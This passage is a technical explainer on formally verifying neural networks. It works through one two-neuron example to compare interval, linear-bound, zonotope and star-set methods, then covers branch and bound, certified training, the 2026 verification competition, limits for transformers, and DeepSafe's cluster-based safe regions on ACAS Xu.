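The lower bound depends on the slope. If both neurons use the same slope a, their lower lines add up to 2a·x1, which can fall to −2a. CROWN picks the slope that minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU, which is a = 1 if u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise. Here u equals |l|, so both slopes leave the same area and the rule selects a = 1. This gives a lower bound of −2, which is worse than the 0 from plain intervals. Setting a = 0 would also give 0, but the rule chooses each neuron's slope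 separately, without considering the output bound.

CROWN's rule for the lower line does better on average than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on a CIFAR-10 network (a classifier of small colour photographs) with seven layers of 1,024 neurons. They measured the largest change per pixel for which each method could prove that the network would never choose one randomly selected wrong label. The average was 0.00169 for CROWN, 26% higher than Fast-Lin's 0.00134. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, CROWN's average is less than half a step.

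Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a method now known as α-CROWN. It adjusts the slope of each undecided neuron's lower line by gradient steps to improve the bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. In the two-neuron example, the lower bound is −2 times the larger slope, so setting both slopes to 0 raises the bound to the exact minimum. The upper bound stays at 3 because it uses only the neurons' upper lines, as both output weights are positive.

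Xu and colleagues place DeepPoly, another widely used verifier, in the same family. These methods run quickly on graphics processors because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, still relies on optimised slopes.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope is a shape given by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. Each of its points is the centre plus a sum of the generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, picture it as the shadow of a cube with one dimension per generator. A layer's weights and biases transform the centre and generators exactly. For an undecided ReLU, the method uses a linear approximation and adds a new generator to cover the error.

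In the two-neuron example, each ReLU becomes z/2 + 0.5 + 0.5β, where β is a new factor between −1 and 1. The output is x1 + 1 plus two error terms of at most 0.5 each, so its range is [−1, 3]. The impossible negative values appear because a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, while a ReLU cuts its output off at 0.

Constrained zonotopes add linear inequalities on the factors, which lets them represent any bounded convex shape with flat faces. Star sets have essentially the same form. They can require each ReLU's output to be at least 0, at least z and at most the upper line, which makes the range in the example [0, 3]. Computing each bound requires solving a linear program.

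| Method | Range in the two-neuron example |
|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 2] |
| Plain intervals, or ReluVal without splitting | [0, 4] |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 (CROWN's rule) | [−2, 3] |
| Linear bounds, slope 1/2 (Fast-Lin), or a zonotope | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 (α-CROWN), or a star set | [0, 3] |

None of the approximate methods proves the limit of 2.5.

### How the excess grows

With plain intervals, the excess width can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose one layer replaces two values a and b with a + b and a − b, and the next layer does the same and halves the results. If large biases keep all the ReLUs on, the two layers together return the original a and b, shifted by constants. But the first layer doubles the width of each interval, and the second doubles it again before halving it, so every pair of layers doubles the computed width. After ten pairs, the intervals are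 1,024 times their true width. Linear bounds are exact here because every ReLU is always on.

Linear bounds introduce excess at undecided neurons. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). If the sum z lies between −2 and 2, this gap is 1, but if excess from earlier layers has widened the computed limits to −4 and 4, it is 2. Overly wide limits can also make a neuron that is always on look undecided. Each layer's excess therefore tends to increase the next layer's.

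Bounds exceed the true range by less when the input region is smaller. If both inputs in the two-neuron example run from −r to r, the true maximum is 2r, the linear bound is 3r and the interval bound is 4r. For r = 0.8, the linear bound of 2.4 is low enough to prove the limit, but the interval bound of 3.2 is still too high. Wang and colleagues prove that the excess from interval propagation shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the boxes. In their steering example, cutting the angle's range in half and combining the two results narrows the output interval from [0, 22] to [2, 20]. When a bound is inconclusive, many verifiers split the region and try again.

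### Merging neurons into an interval network

Another way to save time is to shrink the network before computing its range. In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, Prabhakar and Afzal merge groups of neurons within a layer and replace the single weight on each connection with an interval that spans the original weights. If the connection leaves a merged neuron, they also multiply the interval by the number of neurons in the group.

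Merging both hidden neurons of the two-neuron example leaves one neuron, ReLU(x1 + w·x2), where w can be anything from −1 to 1 and the output weight is 2. If the output weight were 1, the input (1, 0) would give 1 instead of the correct 2, so the smaller network's possible outputs would no longer include the original's.

The multiplication is sound because ReLU outputs are never negative. For n such values, the weighted sum equals n times their average, multiplied by some number between the smallest and largest weight. The paper states that this holds for all real numbers, which is false, but it only needs to hold for ReLU outputs.

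The merged network outputs 2·ReLU(x1 + w·x2), which reaches 4 at (1, 1) when w = 1. Its range is [0, 4], no tighter than the range from plain intervals, because merging loses the information that x2 enters the two neurons with opposite signs.

Prabhakar and Afzal then compute the merged network's range with a MILP, so the excess comes only from the merging. On an ACAS Xu network, they tried 30 random groupings for each size from 2 to 32 merged neurons per layer. Adding merged neurons lowered the upper bound, most steeply when there were few, but solving times rose sharply. With two merged neurons per layer, the upper bound varied by a factor of 2 depending on which neurons shared a group. These bounds can be compared with each other but not with the true range, because the solver never finished the MILP for the unmerged network.

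### The convex barrier

Linear bounds, zonotopes and basic star sets enclose each ReLU separately in a convex shape (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The smallest convex shape around an undecided ReLU is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). So no method that encloses neurons this way can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses all these triangles. Researchers call this limit the convex barrier.

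A 2019 result by Salman and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, implies that the best choice of slopes reaches the linear program's bound if both start from the same l and u. In practice, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program built on precomputed limits, because adjusting the slopes also narrows l and u in later layers, which shrinks the triangles there. In the two-neuron example those limits are already exact, so no choice of slopes can improve on the linear program's bound of 3.

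Enclosing several neurons together can. The two sums in the example, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, cannot both be large: over the square, |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, it follows that

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1.

Separate upper lines gave x1 + 2. The joint bound is at most 2, which is exact and proves the limit of 2.5. This is difficult in a real network because the number of possible groups is huge, and describing the joint shape of a large group can take very many inequalities.

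Even unlimited computation would not make this approach complete. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves a "universal convex barrier" for multi-neuron methods. A small network shows why this happens when a method encloses whole layers, one after another. For x between −1 and 1, let the first layer compute p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), and the rest of the network compute p − ReLU(p − q), which is the smaller of p and q. One of the two is always 0, so the output is always 0. The reachable pairs (p, q) form an L with ends at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any convex shape that contains the L also contains the point (0.5, 0.5), where the output would be 0.5, so any upper bound computed from that shape is at least 0.5.

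Cutting the region at x = 0 solves this case because each half of the L is a straight line and needs no filling in. The 2024 paper proves that multi-neuron methods become complete if they are allowed to divide the problem into convex pieces or rewrite the network as an equivalent one.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

Developers can also train the network to suit the bounds. Ordinary training minimises the loss, a measure of error, on the training examples. Certified training estimates the worst loss in a ball around each example, at least partly from bounds on the network's outputs, and minimises that estimate.

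The two-neuron example suggests why this lowers accuracy. If training removed the weights on x2, the network would become 2·ReLU(x1), and plain intervals would give its exact range, [0, 2]. But at (0, 1) the new network would output 0, while the original outputs 1.

Loose interval bounds work better for training than tight linear bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier research: tighter bounds make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise, and training with intervals produces networks for which interval bounds are tight.

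Interval bounds overestimate the worst loss, so training on them alone constrains the network too much. Recent methods therefore combine them with adversarial training, which searches the ball around each training input for a damaging input and trains on it. This search underestimates the worst loss, so the combined estimate isn't a sound bound. The guarantee doesn't depend on that estimate, because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

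Melis and colleagues train a "student" network to match the label probabilities of an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design, even on attacked images. A second term in the loss keeps the student's interval bounds tight. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball. An ε of 1/255 is one brightness step.

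| Images | ε | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The drop in accuracy is negligible for handwritten digits but reaches almost 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius. The full drop is probably larger, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy too.

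Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about 0 based on only the first ten images of each test, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds per image. Ten failures in a random sample would still be compatible with a true rate of about 25%. The failures also don't show that the teachers are fragile. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher withstood a strong automated attack on 72.41% of images. The student withstood it on slightly fewer, 68.39%, but the verifier could prove the student robust on nearly all of those.

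Choosing a different kind of network can matter more than refining the training. SortNet replaces ReLUs with a design that limits how fast the outputs can change. At 8/255, it reached a certified accuracy of 40.39%, while the best ReLU network in the comparison reached 35.84%.

The differences between training methods for ReLU networks are small enough that tuning can obscure them. On the colour-image tests, Melis and colleagues beat the best earlier method by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues retuned four older methods, using 300 training runs for each method on each test, and recorded the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. Tuning alone raised both measures by about 2 points for one method on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the methods performed similarly, and plain interval training from 2019 was still among the best options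 for users who prioritise ordinary accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers in this field commonly use results on the test images to choose their settings. When the team chose settings on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, so published figures probably overstate how well certified training works on new images.

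## Splitting into cases until the answer is exact

Bounds that enclose each neuron separately get no lower than 3 on the two-neuron example, so they can't settle whether the output stays within the limit of 2.5. Complete verifiers settle such questions by dividing the problem into cases, such as one where a given neuron is on and one where it is off. Each case is closer to linear than the whole problem, so its bounds are tighter. The specification holds if it holds in every case.

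### Reluplex splits only when repairs fail

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, puts off splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm that keeps a value for every variable and changes a few at a time until all the linear constraints hold. Reluplex gives each hidden neuron one variable for its sum a and another for its output z, and at first ignores the rule z = ReLU(a) that connects them. It then looks for a counterexample as follows:

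1. The simplex method finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, including the one that the output must break the limit.
2. If z = ReLU(a) happens to hold for every neuron, the values describe a real run of the network, and the input is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, Reluplex picks a neuron whose two values don't match and changes one of them so that they do. This may break a linear constraint, which further simplex steps repair.
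4. If the same neuron needs repairing too often, Reluplex splits the problem into a case with a ≥ 0 and z = a, and a case with a ≤ 0 and z = 0.

A case is closed when its linear constraints have no solution. If all cases close, no counterexample exists.

Suppose Reluplex looks for an input to the two-neuron example that makes y at least 2.5. It might begin with both inputs at 0 and the neurons' outputs at 2 and 0.5. The outputs add up to 2.5, but neither matches its neuron's sum, which is 0. Moving the inputs to (1, 1) raises the first sum to 2, which fixes the first neuron. The second sum is still 0, so Reluplex lowers x2 to 0.5. This fixes the second neuron but lowers the first sum to 1.5, so the first neuron's output is wrong again. No input makes y that large, so Reluplex could keep making these repairs forever if it never split.

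With this approach, many neurons may never need a split, but the simplex steps run one after another, which makes poor use of a graphics processor.

### Branch and bound over neurons

Most current tools use branch and bound, which computes a bound for every case and splits the case if the bound is too weak. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The verifier keeps a queue of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes a case from the queue and bounds the output with a fast method. If the bound satisfies the specification, the verifier closes the case. If not, it chooses an undecided neuron and adds two new cases to the queue, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The specification holds if the queue becomes empty.

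In the two-neuron example, with linear bounds, the loop runs like this:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on the first neuron |
| First neuron off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
| First neuron on | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split on the second neuron |
| Both neurons on | 2·x1 | 2 | closed |
| First on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 | closed |

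The three closed cases cover the whole square and prove that y ≤ 2.5. They also show that y never exceeds 2, which is the exact maximum. The verifier closed the case with the first neuron off without splitting on the second, so it needed only three cases to cover four activation patterns.

The method is complete for ReLU networks because the splitting has to end. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and the verifier can find the exact maximum for that case. Verifiers also search for counterexamples, since finding one means they don't need to check the remaining cases.

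The choice of which neuron to split makes no difference here because the example is symmetric. In larger networks it greatly affects the number of cases, so tools rank the undecided neurons by a quick estimate of how much splitting each one would improve the bound.

### Cutting the input box

A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the square in half at x1 = 0 gives an upper bound of 1.33 on the left half, which is below the limit of 2.5, and 2.67 on the right half, which is not. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. The bounds on all three boxes are now below 2.5, which proves the limit for the whole square.

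Cutting the inputs into smaller boxes would never prove a limit of exactly 2. Any box that touches the corner (1, 1) contains inputs that turn the second neuron on and inputs that turn it off, so the bound stays slightly above 2 however small the box is. Splitting on whether each neuron is on or off proves that limit in three cases.

Cutting the input box into smaller boxes works well when there are few inputs. Halving every side once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Tools therefore tend to cut the input box for small controllers and split on neurons for image classifiers.

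### How β-CROWN uses the conditions of a case

Fixing a neuron as on replaces its ReLU with a straight line. It also rules out every input that makes the neuron's sum negative, but ordinary bound propagation still takes the worst case over the whole input box.

The lower end of the range in the two-neuron example shows what goes wrong when a verifier ignores the conditions of a case. Both neurons are on only in the right-hand quarter of the square, where x1 is at least 0, so y = 2·x1 is also at least 0. A verifier that ignores this restriction would apply the same formula to the whole square, where it falls to −2 at the left edge, and could not prove even that y stays above −0.5.

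A linear program would take these conditions into account, but solving one for each of millions of cases is slow. β-CROWN, the method behind the second Greek letter in α,β-CROWN, builds the conditions into the bound itself. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that it attaches an adjustable number β to each split. In the example, the sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0 whenever both neurons are on. Subtracting a non-negative multiple of either can only lower the formula, so

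2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

never exceeds y in this case, whatever non-negative values β1 and β2 take. If both are 0, the formula can still fall to −2. If both are 1, everything cancels and leaves 0, which is the exact minimum.

β-CROWN finds good values by gradient steps, while adjusting the slopes from α-CROWN at the same time. As with the slopes, the bound is sound at every step of the search. A graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once.

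### Clip-and-Verify

A bound that fails to prove the property for a whole box of inputs usually still proves it for part of the box. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) cuts away inputs in that part, since they need no further work.

The first bound in the two-neuron example, x1 + 2, is at most 2.5 wherever x1 is at most 0.5, so only the strip with x1 between 0.5 and 1 still needs checking. On this strip, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the neurons' upper lines add up to 1.6·x1 + 0.8. This new bound is at most 2.4, so the limit holds without any split.

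The boundary of the open part is usually slanted, and the tool has two ways to handle it. One, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains the open part. For each input variable, it sets the others to the ends of their intervals that make the condition easiest to satisfy, then solves for that variable. The tool then re-evaluates the hidden neurons' existing linear formulas over the smaller box. In Zhou and colleagues' example, with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds to recompute the formulas.

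Complete clipping keeps the slanted boundary and uses it to tighten the limits of individual hidden neurons. Like β-CROWN, it uses one multiplier for each condition. With a single condition, the bound plotted against the multiplier is made of straight pieces that rise to a peak, and the tool finds the peak exactly by sorting the points where the pieces meet. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. The commercial solver Gurobi was about as accurate but took 2.47 seconds for the same task, even when limited to ten steps.

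When the verifier splits on neurons, the splits supply the conditions. If a case requires a neuron to be on, the upper formula for that neuron's sum must be at least 0, which is a linear condition on the inputs.

Zhou and colleagues measured the savings on three sets of specifications that α,β-CROWN handles by cutting the inputs:

| Specifications | Measure | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
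| Stability of a drone controller | cases | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
| | time | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | cases | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| | time | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| Databases and video streaming | cases | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |
| | time | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases for the drone controller but cut running time by only 27%, because each remaining case took much more work. On the database and streaming networks, it made the verifier 80% slower. The times without clipping appear to come from an earlier contest, possibly on different hardware, so comparing the number of cases is safer than comparing times.

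The gains are clearest on tasks that were previously out of reach, such as proving that a controller stabilises a simulated drone from a large range of starting states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had no answer after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours after working through 1.1 billion cases. On a version with a larger range of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

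For image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons, the improvement was smaller. The test used 200 specifications for networks that sort photographs into 100 classes, and at most 168 of them could be true. Clipping raised the number proved from 119 to 126. Combined with another technique, which turns closed cases into constraints that also hold in other cases, it raised the number from 121 to 131.

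### How fast the cases multiply

Every split on a neuron replaces one case with two, so n undecided neurons can lead to 2^n cases. If every path needed 30 splits, there would be about a billion cases, roughly as many as in the 22-hour drone proof. Ten more splits on each path would multiply that by 1,024.

In practice, search trees are usually uneven because some cases are settled after a few splits and others need many. Ren and colleagues report trees of 163 to 2,535 cases for five image classifiers. By comparison, a full tree that splits on only 11 neurons has 4,095 cases.

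They also found that the bound nearly always improves from one split to the next along a path. In four of the five networks, it never got worse on at least 97% of paths. Their tool therefore fixes several neurons at once, skipping to the point where it estimates the case will close, and steps back if it has gone too far. This reduced average verification times by 17% to 30% on 500 problems, but it doesn't change how quickly the work grows.

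Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen at George Mason University, rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while keeping its outputs exactly the same, which makes the same specification harder to prove.

### The 2026 competition

The annual contest that Ladner and colleagues report on is the best measure of what these tools can do. In July 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools from 11 teams on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 test sets with 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct verdict, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got none for a timeout or an answer of "unknown". The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each test set scored 100.

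| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Vibecheck was new, and its two developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines several established techniques, among them zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. In the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, only seven tools took part in the final evaluation, and NeuralSAT came second.

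SuperSimple shows how much depends on splitting. Kaulen wrote it as a baseline that searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without splitting into cases. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of that gap comes from test sets it could not handle. On ACAS Xu, which gives a cleaner comparison, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true specifications, while five tools that split into cases proved all of them.

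α,β-CROWN settled 94% of all tasks. That figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because almost a third of them concern tiny text classifiers, on which it settled every one. Without those, the share is 91%. Some other test sets exclude specifications that a simple method can prove, which makes them harder than a random sample would be.

Of the remaining 209 tasks, α,β-CROWN got one wrong and left 208 open. Nearly all of the open ones concern images:

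| Test set | Open tasks | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 77 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 40 | 200 |
| Small image classifiers with short time limits | 28 | 180 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 23 | 200 |
| Networks from certified training, selected for difficulty | 22 | 60 |
| Traffic signs | 9 | 45 |
| All others | 9 | 2,488 |

### What a timeout means

A timeout is neither a proof nor a counterexample. It does not show that the network is fragile or, even after a long search, that the specification is probably true. Whether a query times out also depends on the tool and the machine, as the progress on ACAS Xu since 2017 shows.

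Timeouts can hide which of two networks is safer. Before the 2026 contest, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for two classifiers trained by the same method, one wider than the other. Each pixel could change by up to 2/255, and the time limit was 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network | Proved robust | Timed out | True share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
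| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could be more robust. Certified accuracy counts every timeout as a failure, so it is lower for networks that are hard to analyse as well as for those that are easy to fool.

An interrupted run can still be useful if the tool reports what it found. The weakest bound among the open and closed cases is a sound bound for the whole region. If the search on the two-neuron example had stopped after its first split, it would have shown that y is at most 3. The closed cases also remain proved, and a user could check whether an input belongs to one of them by running the network and seeing which neurons are on. The contest records only the verdict, so its results include none of this.

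### Large networks and transformers

The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for this network, some of which let only a single pixel change. A small enough input region leaves few neurons undecided, even in a huge network, so the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a specification is to prove.

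The contest's vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about 2,000 times fewer than VGG-16. The developers of α,β-CROWN designed this test set, and they reduced the number of layers and simplified some components to make verification feasible. Even so, with each pixel allowed to change by 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 specifications. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the test set contains hardly any false specifications that could expose a faulty proof, and ACT gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere.

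Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are difficult to verify exactly because of a component called attention. An attention head works on tokens, which are pieces of text or image represented as lists of numbers. To set how much one token draws on another, it multiplies a query computed from the first by a key computed from the second. It then converts these scores into weights with a function called softmax and takes a weighted average. Both the query and the key vary with the input, so their product is not piecewise linear, and fixing every ReLU as on or off doesn't make a transformer linear. A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the range of a product or a softmax into smaller intervals, but it may never reach an exact answer.

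Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if each token can vary within a box. The difficulty comes from the product, not the softmax. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. Ataei also developed a tighter bound and tested it on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. On every head, the bound's excess over the true worst case was smaller than that of CROWN or α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These bounds apply to one head at a time, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, and errors in early layers feed into later ones.

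The largest result for a complete language model comes from *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). It checks whether the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 keeps the same top choice for the next token, out of 50,257, when the numbers that represent a text inside the model change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 test inputs. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method relies on a safety factor that its developers chose by testing. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of inputs, but some of the certificates were false. A factor of 2 produced no false certificates in 450 checks.

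Current language models are far larger. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. Memory becomes a problem well before that size. With standard tools, the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds must fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of 27 gigabytes for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Dividing the work between two processors halved the peak, but it also made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Dividing only the stored weights reduced memory use by 34% to 39% and left the bounds unchanged. This helps less during branch and bound, because most of the memory then holds the adjustable slopes, which the tool stores separately for each neuron.

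The input regions are also much smaller than the range of inputs that users of a language model would want to check. Twenty tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form about 10^94 different texts, but a region of radius 0.002 around the internal representation of one text probably contains no other text, so a certificate for it doesn't cover a paraphrase or a misspelling.

The text classifiers in the 2026 contest avoid this problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the developers reduce to 30. A small network with 128 hidden neurons then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The input region is the smallest box around a sentence and its automatically generated variations, such as misspellings and paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 specifications and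 found that 418 hold. Each proof covers every point in its box but doesn't cover Sentence-BERT or a paraphrase that falls outside the box.

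## DeepSafe: choosing regions from labelled data and proving them safe

A verifier needs an input region and the label the network should give there. DeepSafe takes both from labelled data. It groups examples that lie close together and share a label, puts a ball around each group, and runs an exact verifier to check whether the network gives that label everywhere in the ball. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex for the proofs, but another exact verifier could replace it.

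Two simpler ways of choosing regions work badly. A ball around a single example covers little, and if its radius is arbitrary, it may cross a legitimate boundary, where the label should change. The other way is to require that any two inputs closer than some distance ε get the same label, anywhere in the input space. A network can meet this requirement only by giving every input the same label, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can be closer than ε, however small ε is.

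### Grouping the examples

The standard k-means algorithm sorts points into k clusters. It starts from k random centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points (the centroid), and repeats these two steps until no point changes cluster. It normally ignores labels. Gopinath and colleagues first run it with k set to the number of labels. They then rerun it on each cluster with mixed labels, setting k to the number of labels in that cluster, until every cluster has a single label.

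Suppose five examples lie on a line, with stars at 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 and circles at 0.8 and 0.9. With k = 2, the algorithm separates the two stars on the left from the other three points. The group on the right is mixed, so the algorithm runs k-means on it again. Depending on the random start, this gives either {0.8, 0.9} and {1.0}, which are both pure, or {0.8} and {0.9, 1.0}. In the second case, {0.9, 1.0} is still mixed, and splitting it leaves three clusters of one point each. The same data can therefore produce different regions on different runs.

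DeepSafe clusters every input with a known correct label, including validation and test data. Without such data, it can cluster random inputs that the network itself has labelled, but a person then has to check the labels, because otherwise the proof would only compare the network with its own output.

A cluster's outermost points may lie near a boundary between labels. Gopinath and colleagues therefore set the ball's radius to r, the average distance from the centroid to the examples, rather than R, the distance to the farthest one. This leaves some of the examples outside the ball. If the points evenly filled a five-dimensional ball of radius R, r would be 5/6 of R, and only 40% of the points would lie within r of the centroid.

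Even the smaller ball can contain an example with a different label. For instance, a cluster of two points, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), has its centroid at the origin and r = 1. A differently labelled example at (0, 0.9) may belong to another cluster with a closer centroid and still lie inside this ball. A network that labels all three points correctly would then fail the check. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that the right label is uncertain where clusters overlap and rely on the smaller radius to reduce the overlap.

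DeepSafe then ranks the clusters by density, defined as n/r for a cluster of n examples and radius r, and checks the densest first. The reasoning is that a network's label should not change in the middle of many similar examples. However, n/r counts examples per unit of distance, which is a poor measure of crowding in several dimensions. With five inputs, a cluster of 1,000 examples and radius 2 has a density of 500, while one of 100 examples and radius 0.25 has a density of 400. DeepSafe ranks the larger cluster higher, although the smaller one has over 3,000 times as many examples per unit of volume. The distances also depend on how the inputs are scaled, which matters for ACAS Xu because its inputs mix feet, radians and feet per second.

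### One query for each rival label

For a cluster with centroid c, radius r and expected label l, DeepSafe sends the verifier one query for each rival label l′. The query looks for an input x that satisfies both

|x1 − c1| + |x2 − c2| + … + |xd − cd| ≤ r

and

score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l).

ACAS Xu selects the label with the lowest score, so the second inequality is reversed. If no input satisfies the query for any rival label, the network assigns label l to every input in the region.

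DeepSafe uses Reluplex to check the other labels in descending order of their scores at the centroid. The runner-up is the most likely to overtake the expected label, and Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists. The queries are independent, so different machines can check different clusters and labels. The small regions also make each query easier.

A counterexample proves that l′ scored at least as high as the expected label, but not that the network assigned l′ to the input. If the expected label scores 3, l′ scores 4 and a third label scores 5, the input satisfies the query for l′, but the network assigns the third label.

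The two-neuron example becomes a classifier if the label "high" has the score y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and the label "low" always scores 1. Suppose one cluster contains four examples labelled "high", at (0.7, 0), (0.9, 0), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.3). Two of the examples are 0.1 away from the centroid, (0.8, 0), and two are 0.3 away, so R = 0.3 and r = 0.2.

The query covers the diamond |x1 − 0.8| + |x2| ≤ 0.2. There, x1 is at least 0.6 and x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so both neurons are on and y = 2·x1, which is at least 1.2. The score for "low" stays below y throughout the diamond, so the cluster is safe. With the larger radius R, the diamond would reach the point (0.5, 0), where both labels score 1, and the verifier would return this tie as a counterexample. The smaller radius avoids the tie, but the proof then does not cover the two examples at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.3).

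### Results on ACAS Xu

The figures here come from the 2017 preprint of *DeepSafe*. The abstract of the version published at the verification conference ATVA (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018) refers to "many" safe regions but gives no counts.

Gopinath and colleagues tested one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, for which they had 2,662,704 inputs with known labels. They grouped these inputs into 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with only one. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each.

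| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against all four rival advisories | 18 |
| Proved safe against some rivals, no answer for the rest | 9 |
| No answer for any rival | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not accounted for in the preprint | 4 |

The preprint's outcomes add up to 36, and it gives no reason for the missing four. The success rate is 45% (18 of 40) if those four had no result, or 50% (18 of 36) if Gopinath and colleagues left them out on purpose.

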